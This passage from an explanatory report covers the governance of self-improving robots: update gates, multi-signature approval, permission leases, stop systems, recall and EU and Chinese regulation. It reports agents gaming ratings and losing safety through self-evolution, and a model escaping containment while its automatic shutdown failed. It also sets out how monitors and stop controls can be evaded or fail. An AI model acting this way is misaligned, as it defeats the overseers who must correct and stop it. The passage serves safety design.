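Nguyen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly leave a robot's main weights alone and put changes into small modules. One kind is the *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original network. For the 14-gigabyte model in the previous section, an adapter with 1 percent as many weights would be 140 megabytes. Deleting the adapter restores the original network exactly, and testers can switch it on and off to check whether it caused a fault. A small adapter can still change behaviour a great deal, so it has to pass the same tests as any other update.

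In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of robots handling objects to test a staged process for approving updates to such modules. Each new version first went through compatibility checks and tests in a closed environment. It then received live data and calculated commands in a *shadow run*, while the old version still moved the robot. If the new version passed, it took over under monitoring, and the old version was kept so that it could be restored.

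After six rounds of upgrades without the gate, robots completed 72.9 percent of tasks, but 60 percent of the upgrades that went live in the last round were unsafe. With the gate, no unsafe upgrade went live, and robots completed 67.4 percent of tasks, 5.5 percentage points fewer. The shadow runs were useful because the closed test environment alone missed 40 percent of the harmful changes.

Restoring the old version worked in 79.8 percent of cases where a new version went wrong after replacing it. Even when it works, restoration doesn't repair broken objects, and memories from the bad period may remain unless someone removes them. A second survey with the same short title, *Physical AI* (2026), therefore recommends that risky updates start in simulation or a restricted workspace and expand to wider physical use in stages.

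### How self-improvement can erode safety

The best evidence that these checks are needed comes from software agents. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that improved themselves through experience and became less safe without anyone attacking them. The paper calls this *misevolution* and reports it in changes to the agents' models, memory, tools and workflows.

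Memory produced one of the largest effects. A coding agent built on a Qwen model initially refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests. It then summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With those notes available, it refused 54.4 percent, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

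In another test, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. Each score came from only ten test questions, so the exact values are uncertain. A monthly check could miss such a sudden change.

Even workflow changes that seemed harmless made agents less safe. After an automatic optimiser reorganised an agent's workflow to improve its coding, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed answer even when it was the most dangerous. Agents that wrote and later reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of test cases on average, often because the tool had a security flaw or the agent skipped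 a check when reusing it.

Training the weights caused a more gradual decline in safety. Models that trained on problems they had set themselves became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. An agent that operates a computer lost its tendency to avoid phishing websites.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 and mostly measured responses to harmful requests, so the percentages don't predict how often a robot would fall or hurt someone. The agent in the workflow test was also unsafe from the start. The mechanism still matters for robots because a process that rewards success at a task can weaken any behavior the reward doesn't cover. A delivery robot that gets better ratings for speed could learn to leave less room around people. A gate that tested only new weights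 would miss a change in the robot's notes or workflow that had the same effect.

### Changes to the body

Nguyen and colleagues add physical drift as a fifth route to misevolution because robots, unlike software agents, have bodies that wear out. They find that current safeguards largely do not address it. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a design framework for humanoids, treats a robot's shape and joints as constant during operation but its AI models as continuing to change. This simplification is reasonable for a robot that never repairs itself, but it leaves out worn joints and replacement hands.

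Calibration can become outdated without anyone replacing a part. If a shoulder sensor is wrong by one degree, the hand at the end of a 70-centimetre arm will be about 12 millimetres from its position as calculated by the software. The simulator in the update gate will have the same error if it uses the same measurements, so an update may pass its simulated tests and still fail on the real robot.

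A part swap can defeat the safety filter in the same way. Suppose a robot fits a gripper that is 15 centimetres longer than the old one but keeps using the old measurements. When the filter calculates a distance of 30 centimetres to a person, the fingertips are only 15 centimetres away. That is inside the 20-centimetre limit, but the filter still allows the hand to approach.

A missing sensor can be even more misleading. If a disconnected force sensor returns zero, the controller cannot tell whether the hand is pressing on someone's arm or touching nothing. The protected core should therefore require each sensor to send a regularly changing signal, and stop the affected limb if the signal disappears. This check won't detect a camera with tape over its lens, so the core also needs to compare sensors with one another. A learning process that rewards uninterrupted work could favour a blocked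 sensor, because the robot would stop less often.

At a remote site, a robot that can replace its own worn finger may avoid weeks out of service. A sensible procedure would put the robot into a slow, low-force mode after any repair. If the new part is identical, the robot recalibrates, performs a few standard movements and compares the motor currents with their expected values. If the part is different, the robot also repeats the protected safety tests that the part could affect. These tests do not determine whether the law regards the altered robot as a new machine.

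Electronic identities in the parts would let the core detect most swaps, but not swaps of parts without chips, such as brackets and foot pads. The core also needs physical protection because a robot that can open its own covers, or another robot's, might reach it. A tamper switch could erase the core's keys when its housing opens, which would disable the robot until an outside authority commissioned it again. A technician who opened the housing by mistake would also disable the robot.

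### Robots that absorb parts

The most ambitious experiments with robots that change their own bodies used much simpler machines. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots from battery-powered bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres, and has magnets at both ends that attach to other bars. Hod Lipson, whose views on replication appeared earlier, was one of the researchers.

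Six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5 percent faster down a slope. It was faster because it took quicker steps, even though each step covered less ground. In another test, a robot dropped a bar whose battery was running out and picked up a replacement. A finished robot also helped other bars form a tetrahedron, although this worked in only three of the last ten attempts.

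People controlled these robots from a keyboard, sometimes by starting programmed movements, and prepared a carpeted course with slopes, a ledge and an obstacle in the right places. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the bars formed the flat shape with a tail 44.3 percent of the time but never formed the tetrahedron. Each bar started as a finished module with motors, batteries and electronics, and its materials cost more than $200. The experiments show that robots can add and replace standard parts, but not that they can make those parts or choose a useful new body for themselves.

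Wyder and colleagues argue that open-ended physical change requires a small set of simple, interchangeable modules. Humanoids have many specialised parts, which makes this kind of growth difficult. But manufacturers have good reasons to standardise joints and hands, because it would make repairs cheaper and reduce waste. Standardisation would also make it easier for one robot to take working parts from another, which would strengthen the case for giving each joint an identity.

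### The case against freezing a robot

Forbidding all changes would avoid most of these problems, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that a frozen robot gets worse with time, because its gears wear, its sensors drift, and people rearrange the rooms where it works. With a walking policy that was safe when it was new, a robot may take steps that are too short after two years of wear in the knee. A robot that changes should therefore be compared with a frozen robot that has aged, not with one that stays new.

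Much of this supports updates in general, which the manufacturer can write and test. Updates that a robot starts itself have the advantage when each robot needs a different correction. A manufacturer with 10,000 robots can't easily design a separate walking controller for every worn knee, but each robot already has the data to adjust its own controller.

There is stronger experimental evidence that learning during use makes robots more useful than that it makes them safer. In one study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a policy that kept learning succeeded on 20.8 percent of unfamiliar tasks, while the ordinary training method succeeded on none. This is a good reason to let robots learn, but it doesn't show that they become safer, and a robot that can't do an unfamiliar task can usually leave it to a person.

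A reasonable compromise is to let robots make narrow corrections automatically and require outside approval for anything broader. A robot might adjust a joint's calibration by up to two degrees from the certified value. If the joint needed a larger correction, the robot would report for service, since a part is probably failing. New skills and changes to the walking policy would go through the full approval process. Regular tests should continue even when nobody proposes an update, because wear alone can push a robot outside its permitted limits.

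The hardest case is when both the old and the new software fall short of the certified baseline. Suppose wear has reduced the hospital robot's fall recovery from 99.5 to 98 percent. The update that failed at the gate, with 98.9 percent, might now be safer, but it is still below the baseline. Lowering the baseline as the robot wears would allow its performance to get gradually worse, and keeping the old software would leave it with the higher risk of falling. The robot should stop working near patients until someone repairs it. If the hospital can't spare it, a person could approve the update for a fixed period and keep the robot off the stairs.

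## Human approval, stopping and recall

Someone must decide in advance which person can approve an update for a worn hospital robot, what evidence that person needs and how long they may take. The same questions apply to building robots and letting robots order parts. Someone must also be able to stop the robots if an approval turns out to be a mistake.

### Who decides what

The table is an example with invented deadlines, not the policy of any company or regulator. "The authority" means the outside body that issues build quotas and identity certificates.

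| Action | Approver | Evidence required | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a batch | Three of five signers, who work for different organisations | Parts records, faults in the last batch, free inspection capacity | Decision in 10 working days; approval expires after 90 days |
| Commission a unit | The authority's computer; a person handles exceptions | Unused quota, genuine security chip, final test record | One minute; one working day for exceptions |
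| Install a routine update | One safety engineer who did not help write it | Results from the update gate | Decision in two working days; approval expires after 14 days |
| Change the protected core | Three of five signers, including an independent laboratory | Full retest, code review, plan for restoring the old version | Decision in 30 working days |
| Let robots order parts | The owner's purchasing manager, plus the authority for controlled parts | Itemised order, the robot that needs the part, return of the worn part | One working day |

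A request that nobody answers in time is refused. If silence counted as approval, a plant could get a batch through by applying while the signers are on holiday. Unanswered alarms should also default to caution. At OpenAI, staff must halt a flagged process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

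A computer can commission individual robots because the signers have already decided how many there will be. A person doing the job at Liuzhou would see 48 nearly identical records in an eight-hour shift and have almost nothing to decide. Orders for parts need more thought because each order for a wrist actuator looks like a repair, even after forty others. The purchasing manager should therefore see the total number of parts the fleet has ordered beside the number of worn parts it has returned.

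The evidence column has a parallel in AI development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI treats a full *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

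### Three signatures out of five

*Separation of duties* is an old rule from accounting, where the clerk who requests a payment must not also approve it. In a robot company, the engineers who write an update would not run its final tests, the testers would not sign it, and neither group could edit the log that auditors read. If an AI system prepares a request, a different system or a person should write the summary for the signers.

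*Multi-person signing* builds part of this rule into the robot. Five people each hold a private key, and the robot's protected core stores the five matching public keys. The core accepts a change only if at least three of the five people have signed exactly the same file.

Suppose each signer has a 5 percent chance of losing a key to a thief or taking a bribe, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five go wrong is

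10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single signer. The rule also tolerates absences. If each signer is unavailable a tenth of the time, three or more are available 99 percent of the time, whereas a rule that needed all five would work only 59 percent of the time.

The protection from requiring several signatures depends on the signers checking the update independently. If a faulty test bench produces a clean report for a dangerous update 1 percent of the time, and all five signers rely on that report, the chance of a bad approval is at least 1 percent, however many people sign. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several signatures. They had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed the transfer, so the signers saw a routine payment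 and approved a different one.

A second way of checking the transfer might have helped Bybit, but more signers would not have. For a batch of robots, one signer could test a few machines from the line while another compares the parts suppliers' records with the plant's. The signers also need different employers. If one company can dismiss all five, its chief executive effectively controls every key, and the rule does not reduce the concentration of power described earlier.

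Stopping robots should take fewer signatures than starting them. One supervisor should be able to stop every robot at a site without asking anyone. Two signatures would be a reasonable minimum for stopping the whole fleet, because if one were enough, a thief who stole one person's key could disable the robots in every hospital at once.

### Requests and reviewers' hours

Dividing the reviewers' time by the number of requests is a simple test of whether supervision is real. Suppose 10,000 robots each propose one change a night, and a careful check takes 20 minutes. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on checks can do 18, so the fleet needs 556 reviewers. A team of five could properly check 90 requests a day, less than 1 percent of the total. If the team had to answer all 10,000, it could spend about 11 seconds on each.

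People sometimes approve or refuse requests in about a second. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in bulk. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete.

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*, so more time would not solve the whole problem. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced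 radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 percent.

Rare faults are also easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for particular objects. The searchers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer of robot updates would also be looking for something rare, with hundreds of harmless requests for each dangerous one.

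Neither experiment involved robots, so the percentages may not apply to them. Humanoids could make the bias worse for staff who work beside them. Liu and colleagues argue that a humanlike body and movements lead people to credit a robot with understanding and social competence it may not have, but they did not measure the effect on approvals.

Managers can measure how well reviewers catch bad updates by planting faults. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. A fleet owner could add known bad updates to the review queue, block them from reaching any robot, and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers would also see bad requests more often. The refusal rate alone is a poor measure, because a team that refuses nothing may be careless or may be receiving good requests.

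Human oversight can also fail between noticing a problem and acting on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Supervision would still have been rated excellent on usual measures such as response time, because the alert was acknowledged so quickly.

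Automatic monitoring can reduce the reviewers' load, but it misses some violations. Qin and colleagues tested a separate oversight layer for robots in simulation and found that it detected 61.3 percent of violations that arose during a task, while the five alternatives they tested detected none. A supervisor who looked only when the layer raised an alarm would still have missed more than a third of these violations. Making the layer more sensitive would catch more of them but would also interrupt more tasks.

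### What batches and bounds give up

The usual reply to the workload problem is that people can approve similar changes in groups and agree in advance on limits within which robots may adjust themselves. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 nightly changes are small calibration corrections that the protected core can check against fixed limits. Software sorts the other 500 into 25 groups of 20. At 20 minutes a group, reviewing them takes a little over eight hours, which two reviewers can manage.

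The reviewers then no longer see most of what they approve. If one change in a group of 20 is harmful and the reviewer opens two at random, the chance of finding it is 10 percent. The review also depends on the grouping software, since a harmful change that it files among routine ones will probably be approved.

A different weakness of bounds is that people set them before they know the circumstances. A two-degree correction to a shoulder may be harmless on a robot that carries linen and unacceptable on one that lifts patients. Several changes can also be unacceptable together even though each is within its limit. The engineers who choose the bounds decide which changes are allowed, so the three-of-five rule should apply to their choice even if no individual correction needs it.

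These losses are worth accepting, because the realistic alternative is 11 seconds of review per request. Some are also avoidable. Signers who approve a batch of 500 robots could release 50 first and the other 450 only after those have worked for a month. That would slow production, but a fault that appears in the thirtieth robot would affect 50 robots instead of 500.

### A stop that does not end in a fall

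Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary factory arm safe because the arm is bolted to the floor, but a walking humanoid falls over. Safety engineers distinguish a *category 0* stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a *category 1* stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, the technology chief of FORT Robotics, warns that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it. His example is a robot weighing 150 pounds (68 kilograms). Once it starts to tip, it may reach the floor in about a second, too fast for a person at a screen to help.

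The third generation of Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if communication failed. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the remedy, a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and a category 1 stop that also works when contact is lost. The company also gave customers' staff a handheld control for intervening on the spot. Even so, every Digit the company has deployed works behind physical barriers. Agility wants its fifth generation to work without them, at a safe distance from people.

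Kneeling is one way to make a biped stable before its power goes off. Agility's newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Kneeling would be a poor response on a staircase or while carrying a patient, so a designer needs several safe ways for the robot to stop and a rule for choosing among them. A robot might put down its load, step off the stairs and then kneel, using the protective fall described earlier only as a last resort.

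Bivans would go further and have robots slow down, reroute or pause depending on the situation, so that they rarely have to stop completely. He has a commercial interest, because FORT sells robot safety systems, but unnecessary stops do cost money and tempt staff to bypass the safety system. Graded responses are harder to test, because the software must first judge the situation correctly. He also wants safety to become a networked service, with robots in constant wireless contact with a site controller. Digit's falls are a good argument against relying on the network alone, because a robot that receives a stop signal must still be able to work out how to stop without the network's help.

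The Information reports that roboticists disagree about how strict the rules should be, and the international safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots is still a committee draft.

### Stop commands and permission leases

A thick wall, a radio jammer or an intruder who has switched off the robot's receiver can block a remote stop command, leaving the robot running. With a *permission lease*, the robot runs only while it holds a permission signed by the authority. The permission expires after a set time, so the robot repeatedly requests a new one. To stop the robot, the authority stops renewing the lease. An intruder who blocks the connection also prevents renewal, so the robot stops when its current lease expires.

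The protected core should check the lease, since the main computer could otherwise ignore it. The core also needs a clock that nobody can turn back. If the clock loses power, the core can't measure how much of the lease remains, so it should require a new one before the robot works again. When a lease expires, the robot should stop in a way designed in advance. It might still be allowed to walk slowly to its charger.

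With leases, a fault at the authority can stop robots that are behaving properly. If a lease lasts L hours and robots renew it every r hours, no robot stops during the first L − r hours of an outage. Central services do fail for hours. On 11 December 2024, a change to OpenAI's own monitoring software degraded or shut down all its services between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. In an outage of that length, a fleet on one-hour leases would stop entirely within the first hour. With 24-hour leases renewed every hour, every robot would have at least 23 hours left when the outage began, so none would stop.

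The longer lease also lets a robot run for almost another 24 hours if the authority revokes its permission just after a renewal and cannot reach it with a stop command. In that time, a revoked production line working at Liuzhou's pace could assemble 144 more bodies, although they would stay inert if the authority refused to commission them.

One lease length is therefore unlikely to suit every robot. A robot that helps to build robots could have a one-hour lease, because an unnecessary stop only delays production. A hospital robot might need a day, and a robot at a remote mine might need a week. Owners will ask for an emergency code that extends a lease during an outage, which is reasonable if two people must enter it and it works only once. However, each extension also lets a robot keep running longer after its approval has been revoked.

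Leases for humanoids are still a proposal, and they are best combined with stop commands. The command takes seconds to stop the robots that are still in contact, and the lease eventually stops the rest.

### Thirty-five seconds in a data centre

AI companies can stop software in their own buildings much faster than a 24-hour lease can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes its safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and an automatic stop if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

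OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system in which a monitor or a person marks a job for stopping. Each time the job asks the model for more output, the computer running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. There is a delay in stopping the job because the computers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking afresh, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers.

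OpenAI can use such a strict default because its computers have a fast, reliable network and halting a job carries no risk of a fall. A humanoid in a home can fall on someone when it is halted, and it lacks such a network.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or system decides to stop the job. In the September escape, a halt that took 35 seconds from the human acknowledgement could still have left the model running for up to about 18 and a half minutes after it got out. A fleet owner who wants faster stops may gain more from better detection than from shorter leases.

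### Recall from homes and warehouses

Suppose an update lets 2,000 robots install new skills without passing the update gate. Of these, 1,400 work in 14 warehouses and 600 in private homes. The first step is *quarantine*. The manufacturer sends a stop command, and the authority stops renewing the leases. Warehouse managers block all the robots' network connections except the one to the recall service. Nobody should erase the robots yet, because their logs may show what they installed and whether they passed it on.

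When a recall begins, the plant stops production and the authority freezes any unused quota, so that the line doesn't keep adding robots with the same fault. If the recalled robots also carry parts on that line, people must take over their work before production can resume.

*Rollback*, or restoring an earlier version of the software, is the cheapest repair. It worked in about 80 percent of the failed upgrades in the simulation described earlier. At that rate, 400 of the 2,000 robots would still need a technician. Rollback also would not remove skills stored outside the updated software, so the manufacturer has to compare each robot's files with its approved configuration.

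The timing of *key revocation* depends on the fault. Cancelling a robot's identity certificate prevents it from renewing its lease or obtaining the keys to its model weights, but also from proving its identity to the recall service and receiving the repair. For an ordinary software fault, the authority should therefore replace the certificate with a restricted one that permits only diagnosis and repair. If a thief has copied the robot's keys, the authority should fully revoke the certificate before attempting a repair, even though a technician will then have to visit.

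Robots in homes are slow to retrieve. A truck can collect a hundred robots from one warehouse in a day or two. If two people with a van can visit six homes a day, ten vans need two working weeks to visit 600 homes, assuming every owner answers the door. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that about 6 percent of recalled products in consumers' hands were repaired, refunded or replaced. Owners of an expensive robot would probably respond more often, particularly if it had stopped working, but some will have moved or sold it. Someone who depends on a robot for care also needs a replacement before the van arrives.

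Samsung faced a similar difficulty when it recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016. By December, American owners had returned more than 93 percent of the phones, and Samsung prepared an update to stop the rest from charging. The phone company Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because some customers had no other phone for an emergency.

The same recall shows why production should wait until engineers have found the cause. When the first phones caught fire, Samsung blamed one supplier's batteries and sent out replacements with another supplier's batteries. Some of the replacements caught fire too, from a different defect, and Samsung ended production. A robot maker under pressure would also be tempted to restart too early. Before the plant resumes, the three-of-five signers should see evidence that engineers can reproduce the fault, that the repair removes it, and that the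 next batch does not contain it.

Restarting robots can also cause an accident. In one incident at OpenAI, a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and when the pause ended, they all ran at once. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. Robots returning from quarantine could have days of old work orders and updates waiting. The manufacturer should clear those queues first, then return ten robots to work, then a hundred, and renew the other leases only if those robots behave normally.

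## What laws and standards require

No known law forbids robots from building more robots. A manufacturer that let its robots do this without seeking approval would have to follow ordinary rules on product safety, workplaces and trade, but would not need permission for each batch. Laws cover machines that change after sale more thoroughly, and the most detailed rules take effect in the European Union on 20 January 2027.

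### Guidelines for humanoids

In July 2024 five Shanghai industry organisations published China's first governance guidelines for humanoid robots, according to SCMP's *China’s Laws of Robotics* (2024). Under Article 19 of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance*, robots must follow rules set in advance and must not change their task or method without authorisation. Under Article 22, developers should provide a way to interrupt a robot that its user can no longer control. The guidelines are voluntary, and none of the 30 articles mentions replication. Article 19 would cover a screw-tightening robot that began assembling another robot on its own initiative, but not a robot assigned to build as many robots as possible. Read literally, Article 19 would also prohibit a robot from learning a better way to hold a cup without authorisation, because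 that changes its method.

AI Alliance Russia's *Guiding principles for General-Purpose Robots*, from 2025, are also voluntary. They advise developers to keep robots strictly within lawful instructions from an owner or operator, so a robot that copied itself on its owner's orders would comply unless a law prohibited the copying. The principles include a prohibition on robots for sexual needs or simulated intimacy, but none on replication or self-modification.

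China released a six-part national system of humanoid standards in February 2026. It covers the whole industry and the robots' full lifecycle, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). Published descriptions of the parts include safety and ethics but do not mention self-replication. China's ethics-review rules of April 2026 have more force. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that developers of highly autonomous decision systems for hazardous settings need a government-organised expert review in addition to their own review, and that some industrial robots may qualify. A fully automatic robot plant might need such a review, but the experts would examine the development project rather than approve each batch.

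The closest thing to a binding rule is the EU's AI Act, which applies to software. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and one of its explanatory paragraphs lists models copying themselves as one such risk. A model normally falls in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight for each piece of data, so a robot model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion pieces of training data would need about 8 × 10^22, about a hundredth of the threshold.

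### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, would treat a robot built by robots like any other machine. Every machine, even one built for the manufacturer's own use, must have a person or an organisation as its manufacturer. The manufacturer has to assess the machine against the safety requirements and attach the CE mark before anyone puts it into service. A robot body that lacks only its software counts as machinery, so a plant could not avoid these duties by leaving the software out.

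Using robots that nobody took responsibility for would therefore be illegal. But a company that accepted responsibility could build as many as it liked, because the Regulation sets no limit. The Regulation also excludes machinery specially built for military or police use, so it doesn't cover the fleets that would matter most in a coup.

The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the term has no explicit definition. It could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could include any system that learned its behaviour from data, even if that behaviour no longer changes. Intertek expects the term to cover far more systems than many engineers assume.

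The definition affects who checks the robot. If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products. A learned camera system that stops the robot near people would require a notified body, but the manufacturer could normally assess a learned policy for folding towels itself. The distinction is less clear for a walking robot, because the policy that moves its legs also keeps it from falling on someone.

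In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must cover hazards it can foresee from the robot's intended evolution. A company that advertises a robot as able to learn anything would therefore have a very long list of hazards to assess, which gives it a reason to define narrowly what the robot may learn.

### One overnight update under the Regulation

A hospital robot that retrains overnight on its own deliveries might walk at 1.2 metres per second the next morning instead of 1.0, and take a shortcut through a waiting room. With the same braking force, its stopping distance would be 44 percent longer.

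A shortcut through the waiting room may already be unlawful. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If the manufacturer defined that space as corridors and wards, the robot must stay out of the waiting room, even if the shortcut saves time.

Whether an update may make the robot faster depends on which limits it changes. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the robot may not alter them where this could create a hazard, even while learning. An update that raised the maximum speed near people would break this rule, but one that used an existing allowance to walk faster in empty corridors probably would not. A protected core could block the first kind of update and allow the second.

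The robot must at all times be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation, and it must collect evidence of any modification to its installed software. It must also keep a log of the safety-software versions uploaded after sale for five years after each upload. If the software were updated every night, the log would hold about 1,800 versions. The word "uploaded" fits a file from the manufacturer better than weights that changed inside the robot, but the duty to collect evidence of modifications should cover those weights too. Data about the decisions of safety software must remain available for one year. National authorities can request the version log and the decision data to check that the robot complies.

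The last test is whether the update is a *substantial modification*. It is one only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It changes the machine physically or digitally after sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

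If the manufacturer planned for nightly learning that could raise the walking speed to 1.2 metres per second, the update does not meet the second condition, and the manufacturer remains responsible. If the hospital installed another company's training program, which the manufacturer had not planned for, the second condition is met, and the third probably is too, because the robot takes longer to stop. Whether the change is substantial then depends on whether the faster robot needs an extra guard or additional measures to stop it falling over. Even if it needs neither, the hospital could still be breaking workplace safety law by using a more dangerous robot.

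Under Article 18, a person or organisation that carries out a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer and must repeat the assessment. This rule works well when a hospital orders a new arm for its robot, but less well when the robot starts the change, because a robot is neither a person nor an organisation. A court would probably hold responsible whoever switched on the learning or controlled the training process, but the text does not specify this.

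Private owners who modify their own robots for their own use do not become manufacturers, so an unplanned change to a home robot may leave nobody with a duty to reassess it. The definition also refers to a single modification and gives no method for adding up small ones. A future standard could fix this by requiring manufacturers to compare each version with the certified baseline.

### Changes fixed in advance under the AI Act

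Article 43 of the AI Act allows a high-risk system that keeps learning to change without a new assessment if its provider specified the changes and their effect on performance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Other changes need a new assessment if they affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A provider could, for example, specify that a robot may adjust its grip force between 5 and 20 newtons and have the whole range assessed once, but saying that the robot will "improve with experience" would not specify any changes in advance.

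However, this rule will not apply directly to most humanoids. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. To avoid overlapping rules, the amendment left only a few of the Act's articles in force for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

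*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over. The list includes the main technical requirements and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It leaves out Article 43, which clearly assures manufacturers that planned changes need no new assessment. The duty to describe those changes in the technical documentation is one of the main requirements, so it should carry over. A robot maker may then have to describe its planned changes without that assurance. The Machinery Regulation's exemption for changes the manufacturer foresaw fills part of this gap, but it is vaguer.

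The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A humanoid that also evaluated workers' performance could come under the AI Act itself from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). This gives their providers a reason to describe changes as minor.

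Between January 2027 and August 2028, humanoids in Europe may have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Cars and medical devices

Regulators already supervise software changes in two other industries. UN Regulation 156 has been in force since 2021 and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. A carmaker first needs a certificate for its *software update management system*, the organisation and procedures it uses to prepare and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, after which the authority examines the system again.

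Before releasing an update, the carmaker must determine and record whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as braking or steering. If it changes approved performance, the carmaker needs an extension of the approval or a new one. An update to the music player needs no further approval. Software relevant to an approval has an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

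This procedure suits updates that a manufacturer writes and sends to many identical vehicles. It is less suitable for a fleet in which every robot learns something different, because nobody could review that many changes individually.

The *predetermined change control plans* of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are closer to what a learning robot needs. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled medical devices two years later. A manufacturer includes the plan in its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests the manufacturer will use for each one, and the resulting benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan generally need a new application, as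 do significant changes to the plan itself.

The guidance allows for automatic changes and for devices that adapt to a particular hospital. A similar plan for the hospital robot might permit new grasps and new routes within approved corridors, require 10,000 test pushes before each release, and exclude any increase in arm speed. An update that failed the push test would be outside the plan even if it made deliveries faster.

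Medical devices are easier to plan for in one respect. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays has a fixed purpose, and doctors can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. A general-purpose humanoid may have hundreds of tasks, and nobody could write a good test for every combination. Change plans would therefore work best if they covered particular jobs and the robot's other abilities stayed frozen until someone had planned for them.

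### Humanoid standards in late 2026

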